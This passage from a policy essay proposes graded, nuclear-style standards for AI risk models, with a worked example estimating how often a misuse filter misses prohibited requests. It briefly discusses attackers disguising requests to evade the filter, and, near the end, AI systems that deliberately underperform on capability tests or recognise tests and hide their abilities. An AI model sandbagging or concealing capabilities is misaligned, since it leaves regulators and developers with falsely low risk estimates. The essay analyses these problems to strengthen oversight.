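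*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a series of thresholds for hacking ability that would apply to every AI company. An AI system reaches the lowest threshold when it can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers of the most capable AI systems a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to model each large-scale risk, such as help with biological weapons, using "at least state-of-the-art" methods. They can express the estimate as a probability or as a word such as "moderate". They also define "systemic risk tiers", mainly by what the AI system can do.

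All these bands, thresholds and tiers measure danger rather than how well the analysts did their work. The Code requires tests of the AI system to be valid and reproducible, but for the quality of the risk model it relies on the phrase "state of the art".

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes a scale that ranks analyses by how they treat uncertainty. The scale, which comes from a 1996 paper by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, is the nearest thing to a capability category.

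| Level | What the analysis provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard |
| 1 | The worst case |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound on the damage |
| 3 | A single best estimate |
| 4 | One curve showing the chance of exceeding each amount of damage |
| 5 | Several such curves, showing how far experts or data sources disagree |

Touzet and colleagues recommend aiming for the higher levels when the stakes are high. But the levels are based on the form of a risk estimate, not the evidence behind it. The nine cyber risk models produce full probability distributions, as the upper levels require, but their creators would not yet base a decision on them. A graded standard would therefore have to assess the evidence behind each number.

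### Grade each requirement, above a common floor

No nuclear plant's risk model was equally good throughout, and grading each requirement separately showed owners where to spend their money. AI risk models are likely to be just as uneven. In the cyber estimates by Anterola and colleagues, the evidence is strongest for the total harm from cybercrime and weakest for how much a developer reduces the risk by restricting access. An average grade would hide that weakness from a regulator deciding whether restricted access is safe enough. The AI standard should therefore have each requirement graded separately and all the grades published.

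The drawback of this approach is that it takes a lot of work. EPRI had to go through hundreds of requirements for a single nuclear application, and an AI developer may release several systems a year. Drafters could start with a few dozen requirements and divide a requirement into tiers only where simpler work would sometimes be good enough.

A graded standard for AI risk models should require analysts at every tier to search for paths to harm, look for causes that several paths share, and write down their assumptions. The nuclear standard's high-level requirements likewise applied in every category, because when a simple model leaves out a dependency, nothing in the model shows that it is missing.

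A standard for AI risk models should have a separate requirement for one shared cause of error, capability tests that understate what an AI system can do. If testers fail to bring out everything the system can do, or if it deliberately underperforms, every estimate that relies on those tests will be too low at the same time. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility would outweigh every other uncertainty if analysts included it in the risk models.

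Nobody can verify that a list of AI risks is complete. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some paths to a successful attack, and for simplicity they set the allowance for such paths to zero, which is itself a guess. A floor can at least require analysts to state an allowance and defend it. If the known paths give an attacker a 10% chance of success and the analyst guesses 5% for the unknown ones, the total is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%.

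### Define significance by what could change the decision

The nuclear standard's numerical thresholds gave analysts and reviewers a common test, but an optimistic estimate could make an item look too unimportant to check, as with the two pumps. Drafters of AI standards should also use numerical thresholds, but base them on different measures.

If an attack needs three steps, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the whole attack succeeds one time in 100. Every successful attack includes all three steps, so each step has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 100%, and the measure does not distinguish between them. It works better in a nuclear model, where thousands of sequences involve different equipment.

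A better test varies each input over its plausible range. Suppose the developer has promised to keep the attack's chance of success below 0.02.

| Input | Plausible range | Resulting chance of a successful attack | Could it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, estimated at 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.008 to 0.012 | No |
| Third step, estimated at 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.001 to 0.05 | Yes |

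The third step needs the more rigorous analysis. This test also avoids much of the circularity in the pump example, because an input with poor evidence has a wide range and so gets attention even if its central estimate is low.

The weakness of this approach is that someone has to supply the ranges. When nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for Murray and colleagues, they differed greatly in how confident they were about their own uncertainty. An overconfident expert could give too narrow a range and excuse the developer from further work. Drafters could set a minimum width for the range of any input that rests on judgment alone, such as a factor of three in each direction. The figure would be arbitrary, but reviewers could apply it consistently.

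### Tie the tiers to decisions

ASME left users to work out which category each decision needed, and the NRC's general preference for Category II became the default. An AI regulator should publish early on its own list of which category each decision needs, separately from the standard, so that it can change the list without revising the technical text.

The Code rightly requires developers to test a safeguard in more depth the more their case for accepting the risk depends on it. But it sets no levels, so each developer decides how much depth is enough. The table shows what a list of levels might look like for one safeguard, a misuse filter that blocks prohibited requests, such as those for help with an attack.

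| Decision | What the filter contributes | Tier for the filter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Let a small group of identified employees use the system | Little, if other controls limit misuse | 1 |
| Offer it to customers the developer has vetted | Depends on how good the vetting is | 2, unless the vetting is enough by itself |
| Offer it to the public through the developer's servers | Often a main barrier | 2 |
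| Publish the system for anyone to download and modify | Nothing reliable, since users can remove it | No credit for the filter |

Developers might use the list to resist further questions, as George Apostolakis feared licensees would do with ASME's examples. The regulator should therefore state that the list describes typical cases and that the regulator may ask for more. This won't prevent every dispute, but without a list each developer would have to negotiate separately with the regulator.

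The regulator should also state the default tier openly. Category II became the nuclear default without any general rule, largely because one model served many applications. An AI developer will also reuse much of its risk model from one decision to the next, so it would be simpler to announce that Tier 2 applies unless the developer shows that Tier 1 work could not change the decision.

A default can discourage developers from doing anything better, which was Karl Fleming's worry about a "line in the sand". Reviewers could record work that goes beyond Tier 2 in their written reports, so that other developers and the drafters of the next edition can learn from it. This would take little effort, but it would be a weaker incentive than an easier review.

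The nuclear societies removed Category III, the highest tier, which none of the main licensing programs had set as the expected level. AI drafters should start with two tiers and add a third only when they can name a decision that needs it.

The best argument against this advice comes from European law. The Code defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so a standard that stopped at good practice might fall short of what signatories have already promised. But "state of the art" is a poor measure of quality in a young field. The nine cyber risk models were among the most advanced published in 2025, and they were not ready for use in decisions. A developer could match them and still have a risk model too weak to support a public release. Tier 2 should therefore describe the evidence a decision needs. If no current method can supply that evidence, the developer should have to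 report that it cannot meet Tier 2 and justify the release, if it can, on other grounds.

### Keep unequal estimates apart

AI risk models could suffer from masking, as nuclear models with crude fire estimates did, and the errors could go in either direction.

Murray and colleagues convened human experts for one of their nine cyber risk models and also tried using AI systems to simulate experts. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the humans'. On quantities such as the number of attackers, they often predicted a much smaller effect from AI, and they were less uncertain. If a regulator ranked a scenario assessed by humans against one assessed by simulated experts, the difference might come from who or what made the estimates.

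A standard should require developers to report each scenario separately, with the tier of its main inputs and the likely direction of any error. Before settling on a ranking of scenarios, developers should recalculate it with the weaker estimates raised and lowered.

A regulator that limits total harm will still want one number, and developers can provide it by adding up the expected harm from each scenario. This sum is correct even when the scenarios depend on each other, as long as no attack is counted twice. The chance of an exceptionally bad year cannot be found by simple addition. If one flaw in a filter allows several kinds of attack, they may all happen in the same year, and the worst year will be much worse than if the attacks were independent. The developer therefore needs to model the shared flaw before reporting the chance of such a year.

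### Let outsiders assign the tiers

Because of peer review, NRC staff did not have to check each base PRA in depth. An AI standard should also have outside reviewers decide which tier a risk model meets for each requirement and record their findings, and the regulator should be free to audit. Touzet and colleagues describe a similar option in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and the regulator compares the results with limits it set in advance.

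Finding reviewers would be difficult. Nuclear plants could borrow specialists from each other because they had dozens of owners, who did not compete over reactor design. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of part of the Code, includes a statement in which the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter's rules. A reviewer from one of those companies would examine a rival's most sensitive work, so most reviewers would have to come from universities, nonprofits, consulting firms or government.

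The Code already requires outside evaluators for tests of the AI system, with some exceptions. A developer can proceed without them if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty. A standard for risk models could allow the same exception but cap the result at Tier 1, so a developer would gain nothing from a half-hearted search.

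Regulators could also test the reviewers. Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to check twelve probabilities, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. A test of one expert on three errors is weak evidence about reviewers in general, but the method takes little effort, and a regulator could use it routinely to catch reviewers who approve whatever they receive. To test whether reviewers can spot something the risk model leaves out, the regulator would also have to delete a path to harm and check whether they notice.

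### A draft requirement for a misuse filter

A requirement for the filter could begin with text that applies in both tiers: "ESTIMATE the probability that the filter fails to block a prohibited request." Both tiers would also require the developer to define a prohibited request, name the versions of the filter and the AI system, and repeat the estimate when either one changes in a way that could affect the result. The tiers would differ as follows.

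| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | An estimate for comparable filters, with reasons for treating them as comparable | The same estimate, updated with the developer's own tests |
| Value to use | The 95th percentile of the estimate | The mean, with a 90% interval |
| Tests | None required | A number fixed in advance, including attempts by skilled testers to evade the filter |
| Breakdown | None required | A separate estimate for each main method of evasion |

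Suppose experience with other filters suggests that they miss 5% of prohibited requests. The developer expresses this as a beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 19, which has a mean of 1/20 and carries the weight of one miss in 20 tests. It then runs 120 tests of its own, and the filter misses 18 of the requests. The update works exactly as it did for the pump:

(1 + 18) / (20 + 120) = 19 / 140 ≈ 13.6%

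If users send 1,000 prohibited requests a month, the generic estimate implies that 50 get through. The updated estimate implies about 136, with a 90% interval of roughly 91 to 186. A developer whose safety case allows 100 a month would have released the system based on the generic estimate, but should not release it based on the updated one.

Tier 1 requires the 95th percentile because a generic average can be too low, as it was for the pumps. Here, the 95th percentile of the generic estimate is 14.6%, or 146 requests a month, so the developer would exceed its limit at Tier 1 as well. It would have to improve the filter or run tests to show that the filter performs better than the estimate. Tier 1 takes less work but usually gives a less favorable result. A high value can distort a ranking, so the developer should not use it to compare the filter with other safeguards.

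Developers need to fix the number of tests in advance because they could otherwise stop when the results look good, and small samples are easy to misread. Anterola and colleagues point out that 2 successes in 10 trials are consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%.

The breakdown by method may matter most. Suppose 100 of the 120 tests were plainly worded requests, of which the filter missed 3, and the other 20 were disguised requests, of which it missed 15. The overall figure of 13.6% is far from the miss rate for either group. People who intend harm will learn to disguise their requests, and the filter will miss about three in four of those.

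Updating does not fix this automatically. If the developer applies the same generic estimate to the disguised requests, the result is (1 + 15) / (20 + 20), or 40%, because the data from other filters still count for half the evidence. A disagreement this large suggests that the generic data do not fit the disguised requests, and the developer should set them aside for that group.

### Where the nuclear analogy is weak

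Category II was based on what good analysts were already doing, but Murray and colleagues describe quantitative risk modeling for AI as still at an early stage. So drafters of an AI standard could easily turn one team's early choices into a requirement for everyone.

The NRC has endorsed the standard for non-light-water reactors only for trial use, and an AI standard could start on the same terms. But AI drafters have no equivalent of the standard for existing plants, which the nuclear drafters could borrow from. Their first Tier 2 should therefore focus on evidence and documentation, and mostly leave the choice of method open.

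The shortage of data is a more serious problem. A nuclear analyst can count how often plants lose grid power or how often a type of pump fails to start. Reports of harm from AI are too scarce for robust statistics, and even the amount of harm that occurs without AI is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The two figures cover different things, and an analyst who chose the wrong one would be off by a factor of 30 before considering AI. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot support a numerical threshold.

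The shortage does not affect every part of a risk model equally. A developer can run 120 tests of a filter far faster than a plant can accumulate 800 demands on its pumps. It can also measure many of the AI system's abilities directly, but it cannot measure how many people will attempt an attack or how much damage they will do. This strengthens the case for grading each requirement separately, because Tier 2 is achievable now for the filter and may not be for the number of attackers. A high grade for the filter should therefore never replace the rest of the analysis.

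AI systems also change much faster than reactors, so a risk model could be out of date before its reviewers finish. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, never completed the simulated network attack in ten attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, from April, completed it in six out of ten. Results also depend on how much computing the testers allow, and a system that fails with a small amount may succeed with more.

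Estimates should therefore expire when the AI system changes materially, and test results should state the computing budget. The requirements would last longer. The draft text for the filter, for example, would have applied equally to both versions of Claude, although the answers might have been very different. The drafters would still need to make major revisions more often than the nuclear societies, which went nine years between them. The chairs who led the Code's drafting suggest reviewing it regularly, for example every two years.

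Expert judgment is a bottleneck. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and the relevant kind of harm. Developers could reuse the parts that a new release does not affect, such as the baseline harm without AI. For the rest, they would need faster methods or have to wait for the experts.

The hardest difference to accommodate is that attackers, unlike pumps, adapt and look for weaknesses the analyst did not test. Someone who wants to get past a filter will try again. If the filter misses 5% of requests, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 40% of the time, and if it misses 13.6%, they would do so 77% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and share what works.

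Analysts can address part of this by estimating how likely an attacker with a given level of skill and number of attempts is to succeed. They can then keep testing after release and redo the estimate whenever a new disguise is discovered. The miss rate is then closer to a running measurement than to a property of the filter. A new disguise will still take time to show up in the data, and the worst harm might happen in that interval.

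The AI system may adapt as well. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They add that analysts cannot divide an AI system into parts with known failure rates, as they can with a power network. Analysts can still divide up what surrounds the system, including the filter, the checks on users and the steps of an attack, and a graded standard could work reasonably well there. But if a system can recognize a test and hide its capabilities, more tests of the same kind will only make a wrong estimate look more precise.

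For that case, a standard should not allow Tier 2 based on test results alone. The developer would also need evidence that the system was not deliberately underperforming, and current methods may not be able to provide it. Nuclear regulators never relied on risk estimates alone; they also required defense in depth. Touzet and colleagues found a similar mix of fixed safety requirements and probabilities in all five industries they studied, but they warn that fixed guarantees are harder to obtain for AI because nobody fully understands how the systems work inside. Until that changes, regulators will need limits that do not depend on the risk model being right, such as restricting who can use a system or what it can control.
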